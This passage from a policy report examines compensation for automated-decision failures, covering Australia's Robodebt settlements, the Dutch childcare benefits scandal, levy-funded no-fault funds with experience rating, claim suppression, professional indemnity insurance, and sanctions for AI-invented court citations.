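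Glenn also addressed a figure that critics had called the error rate. In about 20% of cases, the department raised no debt once the person had contacted it, much the same share as under the old manual process. He was right that this was not an error rate, but the real error rate could have been much higher. The 20% included only people who had answered the letter and cleared themselves, so it missed anyone who never received the letter or could not find a payslip from six years earlier. These were the people whose debts were based on averages. To measure the error rate, the inquiry needed to check a random sample of unanswered cases against employers' wage records.

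Officials also misled the Ombudsman. A senior assistant Ombudsman told the Royal Commission that she had never seen several documents that questioned the scheme's legality (The New Daily, 2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry.

The deception does not explain everything the inquiry missed. The Ombudsman's staff had drafted a passage about legality, and Glenn left it out. The Royal Commission thought he could have included it even though he had not resolved the question. According to The Canberra Times, the commission concluded that the inquiry "did more harm than good" because the scheme's defenders could use it to deflect criticism. In April 2019 the Ombudsman's office said it was pleased with the department's progress on the eight recommendations, but the scheme collapsed seven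 months later. A deployer can carry out every recommendation of an outside review and still run a system that gives wrong answers if the reviewers examined its letters and website but did not check the calculation.

### Two settlements and a Royal Commission

The government agreed to settle the class action in November 2020 without admitting liability, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. The government paid A$112 million on top of the refunds, or less than A$300 on average for each of the 381,000 people who had paid money.

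A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. The Commission obtained over 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The claimants' lawyers did not have access to many of them in 2021. These documents supported a much more serious claim, *misfeasance in public office*. A claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew or did not care that it would probably hurt someone. Two members of the class action asked to appeal against the first settlement on this basis.

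In September 2025 the Australian government settled again over Robodebt, for A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in costs. Attorney-General Rowland announced the settlement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026 and called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration". A litigation funder receives A$35 million of the compensation.

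| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts claimed unlawfully | A$1,763m |
| Part of those debts collected | A$751m |
| First settlement | A$112m |
| Second settlement, compensation | A$475m |
| Second settlement, legal and administrative costs (maximum) | A$73.5m |

Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that amount, so nearly three-quarters of it seems to be money the government had no right to. The government paid about A$660 million beyond that, in the settlements.

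About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, and they can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for most people from whom the government took money they did not owe, and they do not have to prove any further loss. It is A$1,000 for people who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, if they can show that the false debt harmed them. People who think they lost more can ask for an individual assessment, through which they may receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm, as well as compensation for financial losses and interest. People can also claim if the debt contributed to the death of someone close to them and they became mentally ill as a result.

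The main advantage of the fixed payment is speed. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, Services Australia expected fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual payments in mid-2028. Someone the department wrongly pursued in 2016 could wait 12 years for an individual payment.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate of their income and childcare costs, and settle any difference later. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, then gave new ones a risk score. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, and that the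 staff who reviewed the highest-scoring applications did not know why they had scored so high.

Most of the financial damage came from how officials applied the law when they found something wrong, since a high score did not by itself create a debt. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the costs, officials could demand the full €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. The authority also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused them affordable repayment plans. Other families came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childcare agency. It is unclear how many victims the model picked out. Even a perfectly accurate model would have flagged honest parents with small paperwork errors, and officials would still have reclaimed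 everything from them.

A model like the Dutch one is harder to test than Robodebt because nobody could find the fault by working through one case on paper. The authority would have had to compare scores for groups of parents who differed only in nationality, and check a random sample of low-scoring applications. Without that sample, retraining can reinforce the model's mistakes, because officials find more errors among the people they check most, and those errors become the next round of training data.

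The Dutch cabinet promised in December 2020 to pay €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, even those who had lost less. Parents with larger losses could apply for more. Nearly 70,000 applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the authorities have recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. By 2022 the government already expected the whole operation to cost more than €5 billion, and the cost has grown since.

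By early 2026 staff had finished almost all the individual assessments of whether a parent was a victim, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a copy of the government's progress report. Compensation for losses above €30,000 is much slower. Parents can list their losses on MijnHerstel, a government website, or go to SGH, a foundation that listens to their story and works out an amount. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that parents can get an offer through the website in a month, and that SGH takes three times as long. Four in five parents choose SGH anyway. Some now wait 180 days before SGH takes up their claim, according to parliamentary questions by Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*.

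The government wants every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. To meet that deadline, SGH would need to complete at least 675 cases a month, but it completes about 300, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At the current rate, it would complete 4,500 cases in the 15 months from October 2026, instead of the required 10,100 or so, and would finish in the middle of 2029. The minister responsible has appointed a taskforce to speed up the work.

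The number of claims could still rise. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. Children already receive a fixed payment of up to €10,000, depending on their age.

### Flat and individual payments

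A flat payment reaches people quickly and spares them having to prove what they lost years ago, often when they were too poor or ill to keep records. But it overpays some people and underpays others. An individual award can match the loss more closely, but someone has to assess each claim, and the claimant has to relive what happened.

How much checking is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the payment. If it costs €3,000 to establish whether a Dutch parent is a victim, and each wrong payment stopped saves €30,000, checking saves money overall when more than one applicant in ten is ineligible. Australia has set aside up to A$60 million for administration, or A$480 per registered person. If checking a A$1,750 payment cost that much, it would save money only if more than 27% of applicants were ineligible.

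The Netherlands paid a large flat sum under a loose definition of who should get it. At least 20,000 parents who were not victims received €30,000 or more, according to an investigation by the newspaper NRC, summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). They would make up perhaps half of all recognised parents, and their payments would total at least €600 million. The estimate comes from seven people close to the assessments, not from an audit. Internal memos show that officials had warned about the problem for years and that their superiors ignored the warnings. The finance ministry will not ask for the money back.

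The generous payment attracted doubtful applications, and real victims waited longer while staff dealt with them. A smaller first payment, say €5,000, would have attracted fewer such applications and helped families with urgent debts just as soon, though it would have been politically awkward for a cabinet that was apologising for years of treating families with suspicion.

Australia could identify the people affected more easily because Robodebt followed fixed rules. The government could search its own records for every debt that came from income averaging and sort people into categories without interviewing them. Dutch assessors had to judge whether officials had treated a parent unfairly, in cases where a risk score, a tip-off and an official's suspicion might all have contributed.

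Offering people a choice reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. In Australia, people with small losses can take the quick payment, which leaves more time for serious claims. Dutch parents also had a choice, and most chose the slow route. They may have distrusted a government website because of how the government had treated them, or expected a foundation to award more. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that a bill sent to parliament in October 2026 would clarify the steps, deadlines and support for parents who get help from their municipality.

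### Whether compensation deters public agencies

Daryl Levinson, an American law professor, argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments do not fit the economic model of care, which assumes that whoever pays wants to keep the money. A company's managers answer to owners who lose money when it pays damages, but a government pays with taxes, and its leaders care about votes, budgets and policies. Compensation influences these leaders only if it hurts them politically, which is not guaranteed. Levinson added that compensation can make harmful policies easier to pursue, because people who expect payment have less reason to organise against them.

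Robodebt supports much of this. The A$660 million that the government paid beyond the debts themselves comes to about A$24 for each person in Australia, too little for most taxpayers to notice. The savings appeared in the budget immediately, years before the settlements. A government of the other party agreed to the larger settlement, and its attorney-general used the announcement to condemn "the heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government". The payment probably helped that government with voters more than it hurt.

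Two Dutch fines moved money from one part of the state to another. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 over a fraud blacklist.

Those who think governments can still learn from such cases point to politics and public inquiries. A minister may worry more about press coverage of a A$475 million payment than about the payment itself, and an inquiry can name the people who ignored a warning. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, but the political penalty was brief. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, led his party to first place in the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. In Australia, Scott Morrison took the Robodebt proposal to Cabinet as a minister in 2015 and won the 2019 election as prime minister while the scheme was still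 running. The Royal Commission found that he had failed to make sure Cabinet was properly informed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct on his part.

Compensation and inquiries also depend on each other. The first Australian settlement revealed little about what officials had known. The Royal Commission's documents then made a second claim possible, and the state's total payment rose almost sixfold. If the claimants' lawyers had seen the 2014 legal advice from the start, the first settlement might have been much larger.

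In both countries, the worst practice stopped before the government agreed to compensate anyone. Australia stopped averaging after the Solicitor-General's advice, while Amato's case was still before the court, and a change in the Dutch court's approach ended the all-or-nothing demands. The threat of a class action may have added some pressure near the end of Robodebt. Otherwise, compensation came too late to influence the people who ran either scheme, so any deterrent effect could only be on later government decisions.

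### What changed afterwards

| | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Testing duties | No general duty for automated decisions | EU AI Act duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims |
| Algorithm register | No general public register | Public register since December 2022, without a general legal duty to publish |
| Law on automated decisions | Government framework still in preparation | EU data protection law, older than the scandal's exposure, and the AI Act |
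| Sanctions | Breaches of conduct by 12 officials, corruption findings against two | Cabinet resignation, no prosecution of the tax authority |

Australia acted fastest on the failures that embarrassed the government most. The Parliament of Australia considered a bill that would require officials to help the Ombudsman with investigations. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations of its own, saying the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's advice on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. These changes make it harder to hide legal advice from Cabinet or a watchdog, but they do not require anyone to measure how often automated decisions are wrong.

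The Royal Commission had asked the government to consider a consistent law on automated decisions and a body to audit them. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations fully or in principle. It then consulted on a law for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorised such decisions, and their safeguards differed widely. Since March 2026, the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australian legislation, has stated that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. In 2015, this requirement would have raised the question of whether Robodebt had such authority, but guidance for people drafting new laws does little about systems already in use.

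Three years after the Royal Commission, Australia still had no general law on automated decision-making. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes a bill that the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026 to require transparency, human oversight and a right of review. According to a press report on her website (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own framework.

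Individual officials were punished less than the findings against them might suggest. The Australian Public Service Commission concluded in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but several had already left and could not be penalised under it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of the two people it found corrupt to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to it were not admissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. An inquiry's power to compel people to explain what went wrong can therefore make it harder to punish them for it. Dutch prosecutors declined in 2021 to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

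The Dutch algorithm register lets journalists and researchers see which algorithms some agencies use, but an agency can describe a model there without saying how often it is wrong. The AI Act goes further by requiring testing, record-keeping and human oversight, although it is an EU law and would exist without the Dutch scandal.

A better test is whether other agencies checked their own systems. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, kept using a risk profile to look for fraud until 2023, more than two years after the cabinet fell. Journalists discovered that the profile led to far more checks on students with a migration background. In 2024 the government announced that it would repay about €61 million to more than 10,000 students. The childcare scandal apparently did not lead DUO to find the problem itself, but it may explain why the government paid within months.

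Australia's employment department runs a system that cuts or cancels benefits when jobseekers do not meet their obligations. It began suspending the harshest penalties more than two years ago because of IT errors and unlawful decisions, and in October 2026 it said they would resume. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department promised IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates saw no proof that it had fixed the faults. Suspending the penalties was a clear improvement on Robodebt, which continued for years after officials knew of doubts about its legality. However, the department could have published an error rate before restarting the penalties, and Australian law did not require it to.

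The new rules could also fail to cover another system like Robodebt. The EU's AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover an averaging formula like Robodebt's, although data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions whether or not they use AI. Australia's planned framework covers automated decisions in general. If that includes decisions made by fixed rules, the framework would apply to simple formulas like Robodebt's as well as to learning models.

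## Compensation funds paid for by levies on firms

In Australia and the Netherlands, taxpayers paid for the agencies' mistakes. Some compensation funds instead collect a levy from the firms in an industry and use it to pay the people the industry harms. Many of these funds are *no-fault*, meaning claimants must show what caused their harm but not that anyone was careless. Under a no-fault fund, Moffatt would not have had to prove that Air Canada was negligent.

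The effect on oversight depends largely on how the fund sets the levy. If all firms pay the same rate, a careful deployer saves nothing by making fewer errors. If the levy depends on each firm's record of claims, a deployer can save money by preventing errors, but also by discouraging people from claiming. Compensation schemes for vaccine injuries and workplace injuries have used these two kinds of levy for decades.

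### A flat levy: the US vaccine injury programme

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, mainly to protect the supply of vaccines. Lawsuits had surged, some manufacturers had left the market and others had raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from the health policy research organisation KFF. HRSA, the federal agency that runs the programme, explains in *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* that manufacturers now pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax is therefore 75 cents on a flu vaccine and $2.25 on the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR).

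Suppose a flu vaccination injures a woman's shoulder. She files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. The Health Resources and Services Administration reviews her medical records, and one of eight *special masters*, who work much like judges, decides the case. If an official table lists her injury for that vaccine, and the injury began within the listed period, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise she must prove the link with a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

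An award can cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. The fund pays a fixed $250,000 for a death. It can also pay the lawyer of a claimant who loses, if she claimed in good faith and on a reasonable basis.

A claimant generally cannot sue the manufacturer for more than $1,000 until she has been through the programme. After a judgment, she has 90 days to choose between accepting it and suing. She can also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. Even then, the law generally bars claims for unavoidable side effects.

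By 1 August 2026 the programme had received 30,096 petitions, compensated 13,310 and dismissed 13,360, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). It had paid claimants $5.02 billion and spent another $650 million on legal costs. Decisions take two to three years on average. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of awards is a poor measure of how many people vaccines have harmed.

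The tax does not follow the risk of a claim. The table uses HRSA's figures for petitions filed between 2006 and 2024.

| Vaccine | Compensated claims per million doses | Tax per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 3.1 | $0.75 |
| Tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough (Tdap) | 2.6 | $2.25 |
| HPV | 1.3 | $0.75 |
| MMR | 1.2 | $2.25 |
| Hepatitis A | 0.4 | $0.75 |

The tax on the MMR vaccine is three times the tax on the flu vaccine, but MMR leads to fewer than half as many compensated claims per dose. This comparison is rough because it counts a claim for a sore shoulder the same as one for a lifelong disability. But a manufacturer that halved its vaccine's side effects would still pay the same tax.

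Clinics have even less financial reason to take care, because they pay no levy and the fund still compensates their patients. Better injection technique can prevent many of the shoulder injuries from vaccination, which the official table has included since 2017. Like a clinic, an AI deployer often uses a product that someone else made.

Under the U.S. Code, when the fund pays a claimant, it takes over that person's legal rights and can use them to recover up to the amount it paid from a careless firm. The original law also let a court refer a case to the government for investigation or a lawsuit, but Congress removed that provision in 1987. KFF lists the fund's 2025 income as $131 million in tax, $169 million in interest and $63 million in budget refunds, with no separate entry for money recovered from manufacturers.

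A weak financial incentive to test may be acceptable for vaccines, because a regulator must approve each one before anyone can sell it. Most company chatbots need no such approval, so an AI fund that copied the vaccine tax would need another way to make deployers test them.

To replace the courts, a fund also has to pay people. A separate, taxpayer-funded programme covers COVID-19 vaccines. It has no table of presumed injuries for them, holds no hearings and does not pay claimants' lawyers. By March 2026 it had decided 6,827 claims about these vaccines and found 95 eligible, or 1.4%. The main programme compensated 77% of the petitions it decided between 2016 and 2025. The two programmes receive different claims, but their different rules on proof probably explain much of the gap.

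### Experience rating in workers' compensation

Workers' compensation pays employees who are injured at work, whether or not the employer was careless. In return, they usually give up the right to sue their employer. Employers pay for it through premiums or levies, and many schemes use *experience rating*, which sets a firm's payment partly by its own record of losses:

levy = (1 − *z*) × the class average + *z* × the firm's own losses

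The class average is the average loss among similar firms, and *z* is a number between 0 and 1. If *z* is 0, every firm in the class pays the same, and if *z* is 1, each firm pays for its own losses and has no insurance.

Suppose the class average is £100,000, *z* is 0.4 and a firm's own losses are also £100,000. Its levy is £60,000 + £40,000 = £100,000. If it halves its losses to £50,000, its levy falls to £60,000 + £20,000 = £80,000. The firm keeps only £20,000, or 40%, of the £50,000 saving, and other firms in the class share the rest. If the improvement cost £30,000 a year, society would gain £20,000 a year but the firm would lose £10,000.

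A higher *z* would fix this but would make a firm's levy depend more on luck. Suppose a firm has one £500,000 accident every five years. Its losses average £100,000 a year, but at *z* = 0.4 its levy is £60,000 after a year without an accident and £260,000 after a year with one. A small firm might not survive that increase, and one accident is weak evidence of how careful the firm is. In Ontario, 60–70% of employers had a low rating factor, the local equivalent of *z*, and only about 5% had the highest, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (2012).

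In the earlier chatbot example, testing broke even at a claim rate of 40%. If the company pays into an experience-rated fund instead, the break-even rate becomes 40% divided by *z*. At *z* = 0.8 it is 50%. At *z* = 0.4 it is 100%, so testing breaks even only if every harmed customer claims. At any lower *z*, testing always costs the company more than it saves.

A fund could offset this by making it easier to claim. At *z* = 0.4, the company has a stronger incentive than under strict liability only if the fund makes successful claims more than 2.5 times as common. A free online form that did not ask for proof of fault might achieve that. For a chatbot that gives ten million answers a year, the threshold would rise from 4% to 10%, which a well-publicised fund might reach.

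Timing also weakens the incentive. California bases a firm's rating on three years of losses and leaves out the most recent year. An employer that improves safety in 2026 sees no effect on its premium until 2028. Under the same rule, an AI deployer might have replaced its model twice by then and still be paying a premium based on the old model's errors.

### Whether experience rating reduces injuries

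The largest of the studies here, *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), comes from the bureau that calculates employers' ratings in California. The study covers 14,757 employers whose rating rose from below 100%, which earns a discount, to above 100%, which adds a surcharge. The average rise was 34 percentage points. It compares the change in these employers' claims with the change at 226,177 other rated employers, allowing for industry and size.

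Claims among employers that had moved to a surcharge fell 3% more in the first year and 8% more by the third. The difference reached 11% for injuries that led to payments for lost wages. Medium-sized firms responded most. Construction firms cut claims by 15% more than their peers by the third year, possibly because some clients refuse bids from contractors with poor ratings.

A firm that has an unusually bad year will probably have fewer claims the next year whatever it does. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the change in claims from the year after the bad one. Even in that year, firms moving to a surcharge had over a quarter more claims relative to their payroll than the comparison group, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

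The bureau's headline figure is much less reliable. Employers that received their first rating had 17% fewer claims in the first year than similar unrated employers, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Neuhauser (2012) similarly compared small employers on either side of California's threshold for experience rating, then about $8,000 in annual premium. According to WorkCompCentral, the study found that losses fell by 6–9% at businesses that became experience-rated.

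Canadian researchers found that the design of the scheme also matters. Ontario gave employers large rebates or imposed large surcharges at the end of each year, while British Columbia changed premiums gradually. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) describes a study of about 13,000 organisations in Ontario and 6,600 in British Columbia. Claims fell further and faster in Ontario, but the effect lasted longer in British Columbia.

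A 5–10% reduction in claims would be worthwhile, but all these studies measure the number or cost of claims, and employers can reduce claims without preventing injuries.

### Evidence that employers suppress claims

*Financial incentives in workers' compensation* compared 21,558 Ontario firms with high and low rating factors between 1998 and 2007. Firms with higher factors, which had more money at stake, had fewer claims for injuries that kept people off work and more for injuries that did not. The study found no significant link between the rating factor and the total number of claims, and firms with higher factors did not have fewer permanent injuries.

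This pattern fits employers that bring injured people back to work sooner, either on lighter duties or before they are ready. The authorities also denied more claims at firms with more money at stake, sometimes after the employer appealed. More of these firms' claims reopened after three years, when the costs no longer counted against the employer. The Institute for Work & Health could not distinguish real help for injured workers from efforts to keep costs off the record.

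In British Columbia, about half of workers whose injury or illness kept them off work did not report it to the compensation board, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021). The main reasons were that they did not know they could claim, did not know how, or thought it was not worth the time. The Tyee (2022) reported that *claim suppression*, in which an employer pressures or induces a worker not to claim, affected an estimated 3.7% to 13% of work injuries, and that the researchers thought the lower end more likely.

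Suppression is illegal in the province, but Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of its workers' compensation appeal tribunal, called enforcement "virtually non-existent", according to MacLeod (2025). In Manitoba, the compensation board estimated that about 3,000 claims a year involved "soft" suppression, in which the employer keeps paying the injured worker's wages. OHS Canada put that at nearly 19% of claims.

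None of these figures measures how much experience rating leads employers to suppress claims. Some employers would discourage claims without it, because they fear an inspection or dislike paperwork. But even a small effect could matter. If an extra 4% of injuries had gone unreported after the ratings rose in California, that would account for half of the 8% fall.

Zhang and colleagues did not investigate claim suppression closely, but they argued that injuries involving lost wages are harder to hide, and claims for those injuries fell the most. The Ontario results weaken this argument, since an employer can avoid a lost-wages claim by getting the injured worker back to work quickly. Experience rating probably prevents some injuries, but the fall in claims likely overstates how many.

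### How deployers could suppress claims about AI errors

AI errors would be easier to suppress than injuries because many customers never notice the errors, so a deployer often only has to keep quiet. It could also delete conversation logs as soon as the law allows, blame the employee who approved the AI system's answer, or delay a complaint until the error no longer counts towards its levy.

The levy would give the deployer a reason to do this. At *z* = 0.4, a £100 claim to the fund adds £40 to the deployer's levy. If the deployer persuades the customer to accept a £20 voucher instead, it saves £20 and the customer loses £80. The saving is small, but a bank could offer the voucher automatically to everyone who complains.

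Some deployers would quietly refund the full £100 to avoid publicity or an investigation, just as the Manitoba employers kept paying wages. The customer would lose nothing, but the fund would not learn about the error. If fifty companies used the same faulty model, each could treat its refunds as isolated goodwill payments, and nobody would notice the pattern.

A fund could reduce the suppression of complaints by counting errors itself. Its staff could check a random sample of each deployer's logged answers and charge the deployer for the estimated harm, whether or not anyone had filed a claim. Deployers would then save no money by hiding complaints, but the fund would have to stop them from tampering with the logs. The cost of checking would make this impractical for small firms.

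Deployers could also avoid risky customers. In the model in *Optimal Disability Insurance* (Jansen, 2025), charging employers for disability costs leads them to help employees stay in work but also to hire fewer people with disabilities. The paper cites evidence of such selective hiring from Finland and the Netherlands. A bank whose levy rose with its chatbot's errors might similarly send people with complicated finances to a slow telephone queue. The chatbot's error rate would fall because it would answer only easy questions.

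### Proposals for AI compensation funds

*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes guarantee schemes, inspired by financial regulation and at least partly funded by the industry, for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Existing liability law struggles to assign such harm to anyone. If firms contributed according to their size, a deployer would not pay less for having better oversight. That matters less for harm that no reasonable test could have revealed. But deployers would have a reason to describe ordinary errors as unforeseeable, so before paying a claim, the fund would need to check what testing they had done.

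*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), by an analyst at the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three policies for harm from AI agents, which act with little supervision. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" protects firms from liability if they accept measures such as outside audits, and the "net" is a no-fault fund that pays people quickly. The net alone would reward better oversight only if its levy depended on each deployer's errors.

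Combining a no-fault fund with protection for audited firms would give deployers a reason to get audited. But, as under a fault rule, a deployer that had passed its audit would save nothing by reducing errors further. The protection would also be worth little to a company whose customers rarely sue.

A third proposal covers regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new technology under a regulator's supervision and with temporary exemptions from some rules. Tran argues in *Who Foots the Bill?* that existing sandboxes leave firms to pay most of the compensation when an experiment harms someone, even if the firms followed the rules. Tran proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme modelled on the vaccine programmes. To the extent that the state pays the compensation, a firm does not save money by improving its oversight.

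The regulator would have to create the incentive instead, for example by expelling firms that ignore errors or making them pay the first part of each claim. A sandbox is a good place to try this, because the regulator is already watching the experiment and could ask for every test result.

A flat levy charges firms the same whether or not they monitor their AI systems. Suppose hospitals pay 50p for each scan that an AI system reads, and two hospitals each use the system for 100,000 scans a year. Both pay £50,000. One spends £30,000 a year having doctors recheck a sample, and its errors cost the fund £20,000. The other does no rechecking, and its errors cost the fund £80,000. The first hospital's rechecking prevents £60,000 of harm a year but does not reduce its levy.

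With experience rating at *z* = 0.4 and a class average of £50,000, the careful hospital would pay £38,000 and the careless one £62,000. The £24,000 difference is still less than the £30,000 cost of rechecking. The careful hospital would break even at *z* = 0.5, provided every patient harmed by a missed diagnosis claimed.

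## Professional indemnity insurance for lawyers, consultants and doctors

Lawyers, consultants and doctors usually buy their own *professional indemnity insurance*, which pays when a client suffers loss from their mistakes. Americans call it errors and omissions insurance, or malpractice insurance for doctors and lawyers. A solicitor who sends out a contract that an AI system drafted is still responsible for it, so an ordinary policy can cover AI errors without mentioning AI.

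The moral hazard this insurance creates depends on how much professionals still have to pay out of pocket and on whether the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones.

### What a policy covers and how a firm notifies a claim

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) requires law firms in England and Wales to hold a policy that meets its minimum terms. The policy must cover the firm's civil liability for its legal work, with a limit of at least £2 million or £3 million per claim, depending on the type of firm. It must also pay defence costs, with no fixed limit.

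These policies are *claims-made*, which means the policy that pays is the one in force when the client claims, or when the firm first warns its insurer that a claim may come. Suppose a solicitor uses an AI system to draft a lease in 2026, and the system leaves out a rent review. If she spots the error and notifies her insurer in 2027, and the client sues in 2029, the 2027 policy pays.

This gives firms a reason to look for their own errors and report them before renewal. But in Marsh's *2026 Solicitors Proposal Form* (2026), which the insurance broker uses to collect information for insurers, firms state how many claims or "circumstances" they had in each policy year. A firm that rechecks its old AI-drafted leases and reports twenty doubtful ones may therefore look riskier to insurers than one that never checked.

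Under the SRA's terms, insurers may exclude fines, penalties and the costs of disciplinary proceedings. They also don't have to cover fee refunds ordered by the Legal Ombudsman, who decides complaints about lawyers. An order to pay the other side's legal costs can be harder to classify, and cover may depend on the policy's wording.

### What an insured firm still loses

Under most policies, the firm pays the first part of each claim, called the *excess*. The table gives illustrative figures for an AI drafting error that costs a client £60,000.

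| | Insurer | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation, with a £10,000 excess | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Defence lawyers | £25,000 | £0 |
| 40 hours of partners' time at £250 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Premium £4,000 higher for three years | −£12,000 | £12,000 |
| Total | £63,000 | £32,000 |

The error costs £95,000 in total, and the firm bears about a third of that. A check that prevents the error would therefore save the firm much less than it would save everyone combined, unless the firm also expects the error to lose it clients. The SRA lets firms insure the excess separately, which would further weaken their incentive to check.

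If the client had lost only £5,000, the firm would have paid all of the compensation, because the loss is below the excess.

An AI system can also repeat one mistake many times. The minimum terms allow an insurer to treat similar mistakes in related matters as a single claim, and the firm and insurer can agree to apply only one excess. If an AI drafting tool produced a faulty clause that cost the buyers of 100 flats in one development £20,000 each, the losses would total £2 million, but a firm with a £10,000 excess might pay only £10,000. The insurer would then have far more reason than the firm to test the tool.

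### Court filings with invented citations

Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, and lawyers who do not check these citations can repeat them to a judge. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the researcher Damien Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that this had happened. The list had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

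Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers has risen quickly.

| Year | US decisions involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

More lawyers now use AI, and judges know what to look for, so the increase does not prove that lawyers have become less careful. The list also omits invented cases that nobody noticed.

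Many of these decisions end in a warning. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though the figures mix penalties with awards of legal fees. Courts or professional bodies imposed a further punishment in 116 entries. In June 2026, for example, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

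Some judges reduce the professional consequences. A judge in Los Angeles sanctioned a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99 for citing nonexistent cases in several motions. The sanction was one cent below the amount that would have had to be reported to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

Fines of this size give lawyers only a weak reason to check citations, but uninsured damage to their practice can give them a much stronger one. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes an hour, worth $200. If one unchecked brief in twenty contains an invented case and judges catch half of them, checking saves an average of $75 in fines at the $3,000 median. If being caught also costs the lawyer $20,000 in lost time and clients, the average saving rises to $575, which is more than the hour is worth.

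Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist legal tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests published in 2025 in which legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they looked up documents before answering. Newer tools may do better, but roughly 30 to 40 of the American lawyer cases name a product sold to lawyers.

Evidence that a firm took care has helped firms more than the lawyers who made the errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief containing quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, which did not prevent the error but did protect the firm. The court spared it and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500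 personally.

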